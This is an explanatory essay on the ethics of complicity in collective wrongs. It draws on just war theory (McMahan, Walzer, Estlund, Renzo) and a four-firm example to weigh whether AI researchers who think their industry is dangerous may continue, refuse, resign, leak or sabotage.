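# May an individual refuse, leak or sabotage when the whole project is harmful?

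## The situation, the choices and a worked example

The ethics of taking part in a collective wrong is the branch of moral philosophy concerned with what a person may or must do when their army, company or industry is doing something it ought not to do. Most of the writing on it concerns soldiers in unjust wars. Similar questions arise for engineers who design weapons and for researchers at artificial intelligence companies, some of whom believe that their industry's product could kill everyone. Even if the people in these cases agree that the project should stop, none of them can stop it.

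### Three features of the situation

The situation has three features.

- It would be best if every organisation pursuing the project stopped together (collective cessation).
- An organisation that stops without the others (unilateral action) does not stop the project, because the others carry on.
- Each worker adds only a little, and an employer can usually find someone else to do the job (replaceability).

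The problem gets easier if any one of these conditions is missing. If a single factory poisons a river and no rival would take over its business, the owner can end the harm by closing the factory, and an employee may end it by reporting the factory to a regulator. If one engineer knows something that nobody else could work out, her resignation might end the project. If the project does more good than harm, there may be no reason to stop it, though particular tasks within it can still be objectionable.

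*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls AI companies, describes an industry with the first two features. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI laboratories said publicly that their systems were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. According to the paper, each company can slow its own pace but not that of the others. A company that paused while its rivals continued could lose years of work and its place at the front, and the world would be no safer. Countries face the same problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues are generous in taking the executives at their word, since it is convenient for executives to believe that they cannot stop alone, but the problem can be real even if they profit from it.

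In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he was about to join Anthropic, an AI company. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks that its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that the only viable justification for trying is that someone else will build it anyway. Each company can use this justification by pointing to the others, but the companies cannot use it collectively, because no one else would be left to build it.

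Carlsmith also separates three claims. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company build superintelligence on present knowledge. It does not follow that Anthropic should shut down alone, and still less that nobody who worries about safety should work there. Carlsmith had just accepted a job at Anthropic, so he had an interest in keeping these claims separate, but they are different. An argument that the industry should stop, that one firm should stop by itself, or that one employee should leave needs further premises before it supports either of the others.

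### Four firms and a one-in-five risk

In a simple example, four rival firms are racing to build the same technology. Each employs 500 researchers, for a total of 2,000. If even one firm carries on, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that kills one million people. The chance falls to zero only if all four stop.

To compare the options, we need a measure of harm that accounts for the odds. The usual one is expected harm, which Seth Lazar's entry *War* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines as the probability-weighted average of the harms that might result from an option. Here that is 0.2 × 1,000,000 + 0.8 × 0, or 200,000 expected deaths. This figure is an average over two possible outcomes, one in which a million people die and one in which nobody does.

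| Firms that stop | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 200,000 | 0 |
| One | 20% | 200,000 | 0 |
| Two or three | 20% | 200,000 | 0 |
| All four | 0% | 0 | 200,000 |

Closing one firm saves nobody if the other three carry on, but it saves 200,000 people in expectation if they have already closed. A single researcher is in an even weaker position, because her leaving removes only one five-hundredth of the research staff of a firm whose complete closure would, by itself, save no one. Whether her part in the project still matters morally is the subject of a long-running dispute about small contributions.

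Of the example's strong assumptions, the least realistic is probably that the danger is the same whether one firm or four are at work. Carlsmith counts intensifying the race and bringing the technology sooner among the harms a company does. If real companies have these effects, one company's exit could do some good. Suppose that with three firms left the risk were 19% instead of 20%. Then the first firm to close would save 10,000 people in expectation, which is an ordinary reason to close. The example sets this effect to zero on purpose to isolate the hard case, in which stopping alone saves no lives and anyone who thinks a firm or a researcher should do it has to give another reason.

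The example also leaves out any benefits from the technology and assumes that everyone knows the figures. In *Just War Theory*, Lazar complains that philosophers' cases usually assume omniscience, whereas real decisions about war are full of uncertainty. He advises using very artificial cases with care and checking that their conclusions hold up in messy reality. The same caution applies here, because the example of the four firms can show what follows if the risk is 20%, but not how a researcher would come to know that figure or what she should do if half her colleagues put it at 1%.

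### What a worker can do

A researcher at one of the four firms who thinks that the whole project should stop has roughly seven options. They run from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Carry on with the assigned work.
2. Stay and press for change, by arguing with managers and colleagues for more caution, or for an agreement with the other firms.
3. Refuse a task, openly, while keeping the job if the employer allows it.
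4. Resign, without public explanation.
5. Resign and speak out about the danger, without giving away confidential information.
6. Leak, which means disclosing the firm's confidential information to outsiders without permission.
7. Sabotage the work, which means deliberately damaging or impairing it from inside, usually in secret.

Refusing a task, resigning, and resigning to speak out are all forms of refusal, because the worker openly declines to do some or all of the work. Leaking and sabotage are different in kind, because the worker does something to the project without the employer's agreement and often without their knowledge.

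Two researchers at Anthropic who both spoke openly about the dangers of AI made different choices in the same month about whether to keep working there. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and said that the laboratories were racing toward self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that stress-tests whether models behave as intended, stayed. He put the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent and said that his company does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

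Few people start at the far end of the list. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which draws on teaching for mathematics students and uses Coxon as its example, describes how a disagreement with an employer tends to go. The employee first objects, to the employer or to colleagues, and this may be enough to change the request. If not, the employer may reply that this is the job and the employee should get on with it. Some employees then give way. Others keep objecting until the employer threatens to dismiss them, and the threat makes many of them comply, especially those with a mortgage or a family to support.

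Whistleblowing can fall in more than one place on the list, because the word covers any disclosure by an insider that aims to expose wrongdoing or danger, whether through lawful channels or by a leak. A researcher might report a hazard to a regulator while keeping her job, or send internal documents to a journalist after leaving it. Which channels are lawful depends on the country and the employer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing whistleblower protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the large AI models. In 2024 several current and former employees of leading AI companies and other AI researchers signed an open letter that argued for a "right to warn" about advanced AI.

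The list orders the options by how far each departs from what an employer can normally expect and how much direct damage it does. The order does not reflect how much the worker stands to lose or how well the option works. A worker who resigns loses a salary, while a leaker whom nobody traces may lose nothing. In the four-firm example, even sabotage that shut down one firm completely would leave the risk at 20%.

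### Permissible, required, excused, praiseworthy

"Should she resign?" can mean several things, and people who seem to disagree about the answer may be answering different questions. An option is *permissible* if she does no wrong by taking it, and *required* if she would do wrong by not taking it. An act is *excused* if it is wrong but she is not to blame, or is less to blame than usual. An act is *praiseworthy* if she deserves credit for it, often because she sacrificed a great deal or did more than she was morally required to do.

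If resigning is permissible but not required, a colleague who stays does no wrong. If resigning is required, a colleague who stays acts wrongly, though he may be excused if his family depends on his salary. The Primer calls giving way after one objection "an entirely reasonable decision to make as an individual", which could mean either that the employee does nothing wrong or that nobody could fairly blame him. The people whom the project endangers have reason to care about the difference, because an employee who is merely excused has still wronged them.

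Jeff McMahan, in his foreword to *Selective Conscientious Objection*, applies the same distinction to soldiers who say that responsibility for a war lies with their leaders. He argues that even if that were true, it would at most excuse their fighting, not make it permissible. Similarly, an employee who says "I only did what management decided" might be less to blame, but it doesn't follow that the work was permissible.

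An option that would normally be wrong needs a *justification*, a reason strong enough to make it permissible all things considered. Leaking breaks a duty of confidentiality, and sabotage usually involves deceiving colleagues and damaging their work, so both need a justification. Philosophers disagree about whether continuing to work on the project needs one too.

Neither the law nor the consequences alone settle what an individual may do. Lazar imagines a society so violent that the only way to limit killing is to make every assault short of murder legal. It might be right to keep that law, since attempts to change it would make things worse, but it would not follow that you may assault someone. Carlsmith grants that a particular person could make the world better by working for an organisation that does more harm than good, but he treats whether that person is permitted to do so as a further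 question.

### Why philosophers turn to war

War is the most discussed case of individuals taking part in a collective wrong, and most of the arguments about the seven options have a version first developed for soldiers. In *Against "Realism"*, the opening chapter of *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer writes that people caught up in a war are participants as well as victims, and that we are inclined to hold them responsible for what they do, while sometimes accepting that they acted under duress. The same description fits a worried employee, which is one reason the case is so useful. Fichtelberg (2006), in *Applying the Rules of Just War Theory to Engineers*, has already applied the rules to people who work for arms companies.

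In an encyclopedia entry, Lazar calls war a "useful test case for theories of collective action" but adds that intuitions about war are no substitute for such a theory. War is also an imperfect comparison for the four firms. A private soldier cannot end an unjust war, but the state that started it often can, by withdrawing. In the example, neither a single employee nor a whole firm can end the danger.

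Traditional just war theory separates the justice of a war as a whole, *jus ad bellum*, from the justice of conduct within it, *jus in bello*. *The Ethics of War. Part II* (Begby, Reichberg and Syse, 2012) starts from Walzer's line that "War is always judged twice," once for the reasons for fighting and once for the means. *Jus ad bellum* depends on, among other things, whether the war has a just cause, is a last resort and does more good than harm. *Jus in bello* depends on whether soldiers spare civilians, keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage and use the least harmful means they can.

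Traditionalists treat the two judgments as independent. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* attacks their reasoning, which is that soldiers on both sides pose a threat and so may be targets of defensive force, whichever side is in the right. They conclude that soldiers on both sides have the same right to fight, whether or not their war is just, a doctrine called the moral equality of combatants. McMahan, who denies that the judgments are independent, points out a consequence he has not seen any traditionalist mention. If soldiers do no wrong by fighting within the rules, even in an unjust war, there is no general moral basis for refusing to fight in one.

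If the split applied to the four firms, those who run the project would be responsible for its danger. A researcher would answer only for how she does her own job, such as whether she reports her test results honestly. She could think that all four firms ought to close and still do nothing wrong by continuing to work for one of them. Without the split, the wrongness of the project counts against her own work in it, and she needs a justification for continuing. She might have one. Tadros (2016) argues in *Unjust Wars Worth Fighting For* that people are sometimes justified in taking part in an unjust war.

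## The case for refusing: joining in a wrongful war is itself wrong

The philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued since the 1990s that a soldier who fights in an unjust war does wrong by fighting, even if he follows all the rules about how to fight. *The Ethics of Killing in War* (McMahan 2004) restricts this claim to wars without a just cause, meaning an aim that people may pursue by war, such as repelling an invasion. A war with a just cause can still be unjust because it is unnecessary or does more harm than its aim justifies. McMahan suspects that soldiers in wars that are unjust for these reasons have a different moral status, and he sets them aside.

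The argument has five steps:

1. Everyone starts out with a right not to be killed, and a person becomes liable to be killed only by doing something that forfeits the right.
2. Defending yourself or other innocent people against an unjust attack does not forfeit it.
3. Soldiers who resist an unjust invasion have, in general, done nothing else that would.
4. The invaders who kill them are therefore killing people who are not liable, and doing it to achieve unjust aims.
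5. Killing people who are not liable is usually wrong even when it would prevent a greater evil, so it cannot be permissible as a means to an unjust aim.

If the argument works, the moral equality of combatants is false. The defender may shoot the invader, but the invader may not shoot back.

### Why posing a threat is not enough

Traditionalists reject step 2 because they think anyone who poses a threat becomes liable, including a defender. McMahan replies with an example from Walzer, the leading modern traditionalist. During a bank robbery, a guard reaches for his gun and the thief shoots him. The guard posed a threat, but Walzer agrees that the thief is guilty of murder, because he had no right to rob the bank and so no right to fight off the people defending it.

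Walzer thinks soldiers differ from thieves because the state leaves them hardly any choice. It drafts them, misleads them and tells them that fighting is their duty. McMahan thinks Walzer exaggerates these pressures, but his main answer is that they could at most excuse fighting, not justify it. If a conscript fights because he would otherwise go to prison, we might not blame him much. But the threat doesn't make the man he shoots any more liable to be killed, since it came from the conscript's own government.

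McMahan grants one possible exception. On some views, an act is justified if the agent reasonably believes something that, if true, would justify it. An invader who reasonably believed his war was just would then be justified in fighting. McMahan thinks few invaders meet this condition, but whether he is right depends on how much we can expect soldiers to find out.

Walzer also points out that war, unlike robbery, has rules. McMahan answers with a story that the philosopher Derek Parfit told about his mother. Bandits stopped her boat on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to give up her engagement ring or her wedding ring. The rule made the robbery less bad, but it did not give the bandits permission to rob her.

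The traditional test also gives odd results when an unjust war opens with a surprise attack. An army in its barracks with no plans for war threatens nobody. If soldiers are legitimate targets only when they pose a threat, the invaders do wrong when they first attack but stop doing wrong once the defenders start to mobilise against them. An invader who gave fair warning might even avoid doing wrong. A traditionalist could say that the soldiers in barracks are a threat because they would fight if attacked, but the same is true of many civilians.

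McMahan goes further and argues that invaders cannot even follow the rules of *jus in bello*. One of those rules is proportionality, which traditionalists usually judge by weighing the harm an attack does against its contribution to victory. But that requires knowing whether the victory is worth having, and an unjust side's victory normally isn't. McMahan allows some exceptions, though he thinks they are too few to rescue the doctrine. For example, invaders could use force to stop defenders who were about to massacre civilians, provided the invaders could not prevent the massacre by ending their own war.

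An order from the state doesn't change any of this. McMahan accepts that an official in a just legal system may sometimes have to enforce an unjust law, and duties to obey need more discussion than this one example. But he thinks that no official may execute a person he knows to be innocent, even if his role requires it, and he thinks the same of killing for an unjust cause.

### Soldiers as agents of their state

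Another defence of the soldier starts from the idea that wars are fights between states. On this collectivist view, a soldier in battle acts as an agent of his country, so the standards for private killing do not apply to him. McMahan replies to two versions of this view in *Collectivist Defenses of the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2007).

The first comes from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who accepts that a soldier in an unjust war morally wrongs the people he kills. He thinks the soldier still has a political permission to kill as a member of a group, provided the group has an internal order, political aims and a reasonable prospect of achieving them. McMahan calls this "moral alchemy". He asks how people could acquire a right to kill outsiders by forming a group that the outsiders had no part in. Expelling or destroying an ethnic minority is a political aim, and organising to pursue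 it does not make it any more permissible.

McMahan also compares armies with criminal gangs. In domestic law, a person who joins a violent group can be guilty of its crimes without being violent himself. If acting as a group shielded soldiers from blame, it should shield gang members too, and McMahan knows of nobody who accepts that. It would be more consistent to apply the ordinary principles of complicity to soldiers. The collectivist premise can even count against the soldier, because if the state's war is wrong and he acts as its agent, what he does on its behalf would seem to be wrong too.

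Kutz and McMahan disagree less than the charge of alchemy suggests. Kutz mainly wants to explain why we do not punish ordinary soldiers for killing in war, and McMahan does not want to punish them either. They can both say that an invading soldier wrongs his victims but should not be punished. McMahan rejects any inference from this to the claim that the soldier was permitted to kill.

Colonel Daniel Zupan gives the second version. People who form a political community hand over some of their independence to it, and Zupan thinks a soldier who obeys has rightly put the community's judgment on war above his own. McMahan replies that any group with a fair way of making decisions can bind its members to some extent, but no one thinks a member must commit a serious wrong because the group voted for it. If her refusal harms the group, the group should bear that harm, since the bad decision was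 its own. Her refusal may also be the loyal thing to do. Parents who care about a child want the child to be good, even if that makes the child somewhat less happy, and McMahan thinks we should want the same for our country.

Both Kutz and Zupan concede much when the injustice is plain. Zupan doubts that a soldier who truly knew his side was in the wrong could justifiably fight, so he relies on the claim that soldiers never really know. That argument is about the soldier's evidence, and it would also apply to a private mercenary who was equally unsure.

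### How the doctrine makes unjust wars easier to start

McMahan also argues, in *The Prevention of Unjust Wars*, that the traditional doctrine, which he calls the "Permissibility of Participation", does harm. He starts from the fact that political leaders who want an unjust war cannot fight it alone. They need thousands or millions of other people to kill for them, and nearly all of those people agree.

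The doctrine gives a soldier who doubts the war no general moral basis for refusing, and leaves him with a presumptive duty to obey and the threat of punishment if he doesn't. McMahan concludes that such a soldier would be foolish to refuse on the ground that the war is unjust. If soldiers instead believed that fighting in an unjust war was wrong, more of them might refuse, and leaders who expected them to refuse might not start the war.

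Soldiers might also refuse to fight in just wars, but McMahan thinks this much less likely. Soldiers strongly tend to believe that their own country is in the right, even when the evidence is poor. Reasons for doubt are also easier to find when a war really is unjust. A soldier may notice, for example, that he is fighting in a distant country that could never have attacked his own, and that most of its people support the other side. Another worry is that democracies would tolerate refusal while dictatorships would not, giving an advantage to the states most likely to attack. In reply, McMahan points to American law, which already requires soldiers to disobey a "manifestly unlawful" order in battle. He says that a century ago everyone would have expected such a rule to destroy the chain of command, but it has not.

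This is a reasonable conjecture about how soldiers would behave, but McMahan gives no example of an army that gave up the doctrine and then fought fewer unjust wars. The rule about unlawful orders is only a partial precedent, because a soldier who refuses to shoot prisoners stays in the war. The benefit also depends on many soldiers refusing. One soldier's refusal would rarely deter a government, and the five-step argument does not require it to.

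### May refuse, must refuse, liable to attack

The argument is often taken as a single claim about soldiers, but three conclusions are at stake and they need different premises:

- Soldiers *may* refuse to fight in an unjust war.
- They *must* refuse.
- They are *liable* to attack if they fight.

The claim that a soldier may refuse to fight needs the least support. It holds if the injustice of the war gives him a moral reason not to fight and his duty to obey does not outweigh that reason. Someone could accept this and still think that a comrade who fights does nothing wrong.

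In *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, McMahan (2011) defends the stronger claim that a soldier whose government sends him into a war without a just cause should disobey. This follows from the five steps, since a person must not do what is wrong all things considered. Strictly, though, the steps show only that the soldier must not fight for the unjust side, and he could also meet that requirement by staying in uniform and secretly working against his own side's war.

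McMahan bases his theory of what makes people liable to attack on a science-fiction case. A villain kidnaps a woman and puts a device in her brain that forces her to hunt you down. By the time she finds you, an accident has left the villain bedridden and unable to call her off. You can save yourself by shooting her, or by escaping in a car that will start only with the battery from the villain's respirator. Taking the battery would kill him. McMahan thinks that if you kill either of them, it must be the villain. Although he no longer threatens you, he is responsible for the danger and she is not. McMahan concludes that people become liable through moral responsibility for an unjust threat, whether or not they pose it themselves.

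McMahan uses "responsibility" in a weak sense that does not imply blame. A careful driver whose car swerves through no fault of his own is responsible for the danger, because he chose to drive. By this standard, nearly every soldier in an unjust war is responsible to some degree, including those with good excuses. How responsible they are affects how much harm the other side may do to them. He thinks coalition troops in the 1991 war over Kuwait may have been required to run extra risks to spare Iraqi conscripts, whom the regime had threatened into fighting, but not to spare the well-paid volunteers of the Republican Guard.

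Liability to be killed does not require wrongdoing, and does not always follow from it. McMahan imagines a soldier whose duties to a just institution outweigh the wrong of fighting, though he doubts any such soldier exists. That soldier would be justified in fighting, but the people he attacked could still permissibly kill him. A taxpayer who helps fund an unjust war bears some responsibility for it, but so little that killing her would be wildly disproportionate.

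Being liable to defensive force is also different from deserving punishment. McMahan suggests that many slave owners in the American South did not deserve punishment, because almost everyone around them thought slavery was justified. It would still have been permissible to kill them if that had been necessary to free the people they held.

### A legal right to refuse a particular war

Most countries need an army, but anyone who enlists risks having to kill for an unjust cause. McMahan's (2013) Boston Review essay, *The Moral Responsibility of Volunteer Soldiers*, proposes reducing that risk by giving serving soldiers a legal right to refuse to fight in a particular war on moral grounds, even if they are willing to fight in others. This is *selective* conscientious objection, as opposed to the pacifist's objection to all wars.

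To use the right, a soldier would have to satisfy an official body that he was sincere and that his reasons were plausible. Hearing the voice of an alien, for example, would not count. Soldiers who passed would still face a penalty, such as unpleasant work unrelated to the war or repaying part of the wages they earned in training, to deter people who simply want to avoid combat. McMahan admits that the penalty would be unjust to objectors who were right about the war and says that he sees no good solution. He also accepts that the right might hinder some just wars fought to rescue people abroad, where soldiers have less at stake.

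In his foreword on the same subject, McMahan adds a statistical argument against punishing objectors. There are at least as many unjust wars as just ones, since the enemy in a just war is usually fighting an unjust one. Soldiers are also more likely to object when their war really is unjust. So a sincere objector is more likely to be right than wrong, and punishing him would probably wrong him.

Some invented numbers show how much this depends on the first premise. Suppose 3% of soldiers object to an unjust war and 1% to a just one. If 1,000 soldiers are sent to each kind of war, 30 objectors are right and 10 are wrong, so three in four are right. In a country with a better record, which sends 200 soldiers to unjust wars and 1,800 to just ones, 6 objectors are right and 18 are wrong, so only one in four is right. McMahan agrees that a country's record matters when he says joining the Swedish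 army carries less moral risk than joining the Sudanese one. His argument against punishment is therefore weakest in the peaceful democracies most likely to adopt his proposal.

### The Boston Review exchange

Shannon French, the author of a book on warrior codes, attacked the proposal in the Boston Review forum. She agrees with McMahan that war has no separate morality, but she denies that a soldier who kills an enemy soldier is much like a murderer. Murder, she argues, is a personal act with a guilty state of mind, while killing in war is an act of the state, under a mandate from society. She compares soldiers with executioners: if a court condemns an innocent person, we may fault the judge, the jury or the system, but we do not put the executioner on trial, and we would not want him to free prisoners on his own judgment. In her view, a country that fights too many unjust wars should hold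 its leaders to account rather than give the task to soldiers, who are already overburdened.

McMahan answers the point about the mandate with a hypothetical group of stateless people who have no right to kill the citizens of a neighbouring state. They then set up a democracy, elect representatives and start an unjust war against that state. If French is right, they have gained permission to kill their neighbours by voting among themselves. On the burden to soldiers, McMahan says that if they are morally responsible for fighting, they were already responsible before he wrote about it. A legal right to refuse would reduce their burden, because they would no longer have to choose between serious wrongdoing and severe punishment.

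McMahan is more convincing about the mandate than French is about the executioner. The fact that we do not try the executioner shows only that we do not punish him, and McMahan would say the same of most soldiers. Her example also works best when the executioner does not know that the prisoner is innocent. If he knows, it is much harder to believe that he may go ahead. French has a better case when she points out that McMahan wants defence lawyers to do their best for clients they believe to be guilty. McMahan does not address this in his reply, but he could say that a lawyer who wins such a case lets a guilty person go free, whereas the soldier kills someone.

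Kimberley Brownlee supports the proposal but argues in Boston Review that McMahan has misdescribed it. A true right of conscience would protect a sincere person even when he was mistaken, so officials would have to ignore the merits of his reasons. McMahan wants them to judge those reasons, so Brownlee thinks he is proposing a legal *duty* to refuse unjust wars. She argues that a soldier who carries out this duty should face no penalty, just as we do not fine people for paying their taxes, and that one who fights in an unjust war should in principle be punished. She is also more hopeful than McMahan that sincerity can be tested, because a sincere objector speaks up before the fighting starts, accepts the social consequences of refusing openly and tries to persuade others.

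McMahan replies that sincerity is not enough, since a soldier might sincerely object on a ground as trivial as having promised his mother not to fight. A soldier's reasons can be judged without deciding whether he is right, just as a professor can give a good mark to a well-argued essay whose conclusion she rejects. The penalty need not be a punishment. It could deter people without condemning them, as a parking fine does.

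The example of the professor answers the claim that testing a soldier's reasons turns the right to refuse into a duty. Officials could excuse a soldier whose reasons are serious but mistaken, even though a duty to refuse *unjust* wars would not cover him. The example of the parking fine is less helpful, because a fined driver has parked where he should not have, while McMahan's objector may have done exactly what morality required. By McMahan's own account, it is unjust to penalize that objector.

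Other contributors worried about civilian control of the army. Matt Gallagher objected that the proposal would make blaming soldiers part of the law while excusing policymakers. McMahan says that soldiers can act wrongly without being to blame. He adds that he defends only disobeying an order to fight and does not defend fighting without authorisation, because doing wrongful harm is generally worse than allowing it. A case for refusal that relies on this difference does not directly support doing more than refusing.

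### The researcher in the four-firm example

The argument may not carry over from soldiers to employees, but if it does, its main implications are clear enough. The million people at risk have done nothing to forfeit their right not to be killed. A researcher who knows about the risk and keeps helping to build the technology is taking part in a project that endangers them without their agreement. Her managers cannot give her permission to do that, any more than the stateless people could vote themselves permission to kill their neighbours. So she must refuse at least the tasks that advance the dangerous work. If she carries on because she needs the salary, she may have an excuse, but she still does wrong.

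On this argument, the researcher cannot justify staying by saying that the firm will replace her. McMahan considers a soldier whose replacement would kill just as many innocent people, and thinks the soldier's own reason not to kill them is about as strong as it would be if there were no replacement. The argument can therefore require a researcher to leave even though the risk stays at 20%, because it is about what she does to the people in danger, not whether she can rescue them.

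Liability is less of a worry for her than for the soldier. She would bear some responsibility for the threat, and the executives who launched the project would bear more. The executives resemble the managers of the United Fruit Company, who persuaded the American government to overthrow Guatemala's government in 1954. McMahan counts those managers as liable to attack although they never fought. But defensive force has to help remove the threat, and attacking one firm's staff, or even its head, would leave the other three firms at work and the danger unchanged.

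McMahan limits his claims in two ways that make the conclusion less secure for a researcher than for an invading soldier. First, he sets aside disproportionate wars. The four firms may be pursuing good aims, such as new medicines, at a risk that nobody should impose, which is closer to a disproportionate war than to a war of conquest. Second, he exempts some helpers. He thinks an army medic who heals a soldier fighting for the unjust side does no wrong, even if the soldier goes back to the front, because the medic's contribution is too remote to count as an act of war. The person who runs a firm's payroll could probably claim the same exemption, though a researcher who designs the dangerous system could hardly do so.

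## The case for doing one's assigned part: authority, promises and roles

McMahan holds a soldier to the same standard as anyone else who kills. His opponents object that the soldier acts under orders from a state that may have a right to give them. If orders can make it permissible, or even obligatory, to help carry out an injustice, some people who work on a harmful project do nothing wrong. An employee doesn't take orders from a state, but she has signed a contract and accepted a role, which might also bind her.

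### Why Walzer clears the soldier

Walzer defends the moral equality of combatants. In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund reads Walzer's book as basing this on coercion, which McMahan thinks Walzer exaggerates, and on patriotism, which makes it noble to answer one's country's call. Walzer quotes with sympathy a line from *Henry V*: "Our obedience to the king wipes the crime out of us." He applies this even to Erwin Rommel, one of Hitler's generals, whom he describes as a loyal servant who did not choose the wars he fought.

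Estlund thinks neither reason is good enough. Walzer holds soldiers responsible for atrocities, so he must think they have some freedom to disobey. But a soldier can face prison or violence for refusing to shoot captives as well as for refusing to go to war, and it's hard to see how he could be free enough in the first case and not in the second. A soldier can also be patriotic and still ask what his country is fighting for.

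Walzer's doctrine also has a practical defence. Kutz points out in *Soldiers and Moral Tragedy* (2025) that soldiers have less reason to fight by the rules if the enemy will punish them merely for having fought. Governments may also find it easier to make peace if nobody has to decide whether individual soldiers are guilty. Kutz calls his endorsement half-hearted and admits that these reasons may be specious. Even if they are sound, they support only a law that spares ordinary soldiers from punishment, and McMahan already accepts such a law.

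Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman defend the doctrine by arguing from an agreement between states, which all benefit from rules that let both sides' soldiers fight. In *Disagreement by War*, Ripstein (2022) doubts that any agreement could make an otherwise unjustified killing permissible. He adds that a state that had the power to make such killings permissible could apparently use it without other states' consent.

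### Estlund's jailer

Estlund thinks Walzer clears too many soldiers of blame, but he agrees that people sometimes have a duty to carry out an unjust order. His main example is a jailer, Jason, who has watched a trial on television and knows that the convicted man is innocent. The trial was fair and the jurors honestly did their best, but they ignored good evidence. The man was sentenced to 20 years, and Jason could let him escape without anyone knowing it was deliberate. Estlund expects most people to agree that Jason may keep the man in jail, and argues that Jason also has a duty to do so.

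For readers who disagree, he changes the case. The man did embezzle $1,000, but the court gave him 20 years, and no one could justify more than five. If Jason doesn't let him out after five years, Jason will spend the next 15 knowingly jailing someone who ought to be free. Yet few people think a jailer should shorten sentences on his own judgment.

Estlund then replaces the jailer with an executioner who could rig the switch to fail. If capital punishment is ever just, he argues, she may have a duty to execute a man she knows is innocent. McMahan says no official may do that, but he is less sure about imprisonment. Estlund replies that McMahan must either tell the jailer to ignore the verdict too or explain why execution is different. One explanation is that a living prisoner might still be cleared and released. Estlund stipulates that this will never happen, but a real jailer could rarely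 be sure of it.

The order's authority comes from the trial. To show this, Estlund imagines that citizens instead vote on whether they would like the defendant in prison, perhaps because he is a business rival. The procedure is fair, since everyone has one vote, including the defendant. But nobody is trying to find out whether he is guilty, so Jason could no longer say that he leaves that question to others.

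On this model, an order to fight in an unjust war binds a soldier if two conditions hold:

- The decision to go to war came from a democratic process that tries to fight only just wars and tends to succeed.
- The decision was an honest mistake, and not too far from what a reasonable view of the facts would support.

Estlund takes the idea behind the first condition from Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century theologian who wrote that a king who decides alone whether to go to war will make mistakes, and so should consult the many and the wise. Estlund doesn't think the wise should decide, because people reasonably disagree about who is wise. He therefore looks to democracy, but doesn't think free elections are enough. Official deception, tight limits on public debate, or too much power in the hands of people eager for war could deprive the order of its authority.

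The Iraq war of 2003 shows how the second condition works. Suppose the American political system met the first condition, and a soldier had good reason to think that Iraq was no threat. Estlund says the soldier must still fight if the government's contrary view was mistaken but not too unreasonable. If the government's claims were irrational or dishonest, he may, and perhaps must, refuse. His duty can therefore depend on how honest officials were, which he cannot easily check.

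Nazi Germany clearly fails the test. Estlund says that German soldiers who had an acceptable alternative should have refused to fight and done what they could to obstruct the war effort.

Estlund also allows the jailer to resign with due notice, since no one has to stay in the same job forever. He is more doubtful about resigning immediately to avoid a particular order. If the jailer may do that, every replacement may too, and then nobody has a duty to carry out the sentence.

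### The victims are not subject to the authority

Massimo Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, distinguishes the jailer from the soldier. The jailer and his prisoner live under the same court, so the duty to obey the law requires the jailer to lock the door and the prisoner to accept the verdict, even when it is wrong. But people defending themselves against an unjust invasion have no duty to accept the harm caused by the mistake of the invader's parliament, however carefully it deliberated.

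Suppose a fair court in one country mistakenly awards a creditor a house that belongs to a family in another, and sends a bailiff across the border to seize it. The bailiff knows about the mistake. He could defend himself to his own government by pointing to the court's order, but the order would not justify the seizure to the family, who were never under the court's authority. A soldier is in a worse position, because he takes people's lives.

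The first condition in Estlund's theory makes the problem more serious. Christiano (2025), in *War, Legitimacy, and Democracy*, argues that we should respect a democratic decision because doing so treats our fellow citizens as equals. People across the border had no vote, so obeying the majority doesn't treat them as equals. The same objection applies to McMahan's stateless people, who vote to give themselves permission to attack their neighbours.

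Estlund (2025) argues in *The Weight of Authority in War* that if a killing wrongs the victim, it doesn't follow that the soldier is the one who wrongs him, because the commanders might be. This is true and helps Estlund's case, but he uses the jailer to show that responsibility can pass up the chain in this way, and the jailer's victim has a duty to accept the verdict. Estlund needs another example in which responsibility passes up the chain even though the victim has no such duty.

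Estlund offers one in the same article. An army has invaded but has not yet fired a shot. The defending country's leaders reasonably believe that they must resist by force or lose their country, but the invaders are in fact so badly supplied that they would soon have to leave. A soldier who correctly believes that resistance is unnecessary receives an order to fire. If mistaken orders have no authority, he commits murder by obeying, and the order does little to reduce his guilt. Estlund expects many people to find that too harsh.

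The case does have foreign victims, but they are soldiers willingly taking part in a war of aggression. They have much less ground for complaint than people who have threatened no one, so it is risky to generalise from these soldiers to such people. Estlund concludes only that his view is neither obvious nor absurd.

### Ryan's democratic duty and Renzo's presumption

According to Renzo's *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* (2018), Cheyney Ryan argues that we should support political institutions by obeying them even when they go wrong, because they protect our lives and generally fight just wars. Ryan borrows a phrase from Hobbes and says that we must "protect our protectors". He imagines an executioner who knows that sparing an innocent man would ruin the system of punishment and expose her family to criminals whom nothing else deters.

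Renzo replies that a single act of disobedience never endangers the state, and that even widespread disobedience usually doesn't. Ryan's argument therefore applies only in rare emergencies.

Renzo thinks the duty works more like a promise. The practice of promising would survive if you broke your next promise, but you would still have a duty to keep it. Similarly, an order from a legitimate state creates a *pro tanto* duty, meaning a real duty that a stronger one can outweigh. To be legitimate, a state must be at least minimally just. It must also give the order in good faith, because a state that knows its war is unjust cannot create even a weak duty to fight in it.

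In Renzo's theory, the soldier should reason as follows:

1. He starts by presuming that he should obey, and leaves aside the reasons that the state was supposed to weigh for him.
2. If the state may be biased or mistaken and the result could be a grave injustice, he must look into the matter. The more likely and the more serious the mistake, the harder he must look.
3. If he becomes justifiably and sufficiently confident that the war is unjust, he may weigh the reasons himself. His duty not to help kill innocent people will then nearly always win.
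4. If he doesn't reach that level of confidence, he must obey, even if the war is in fact unjust.

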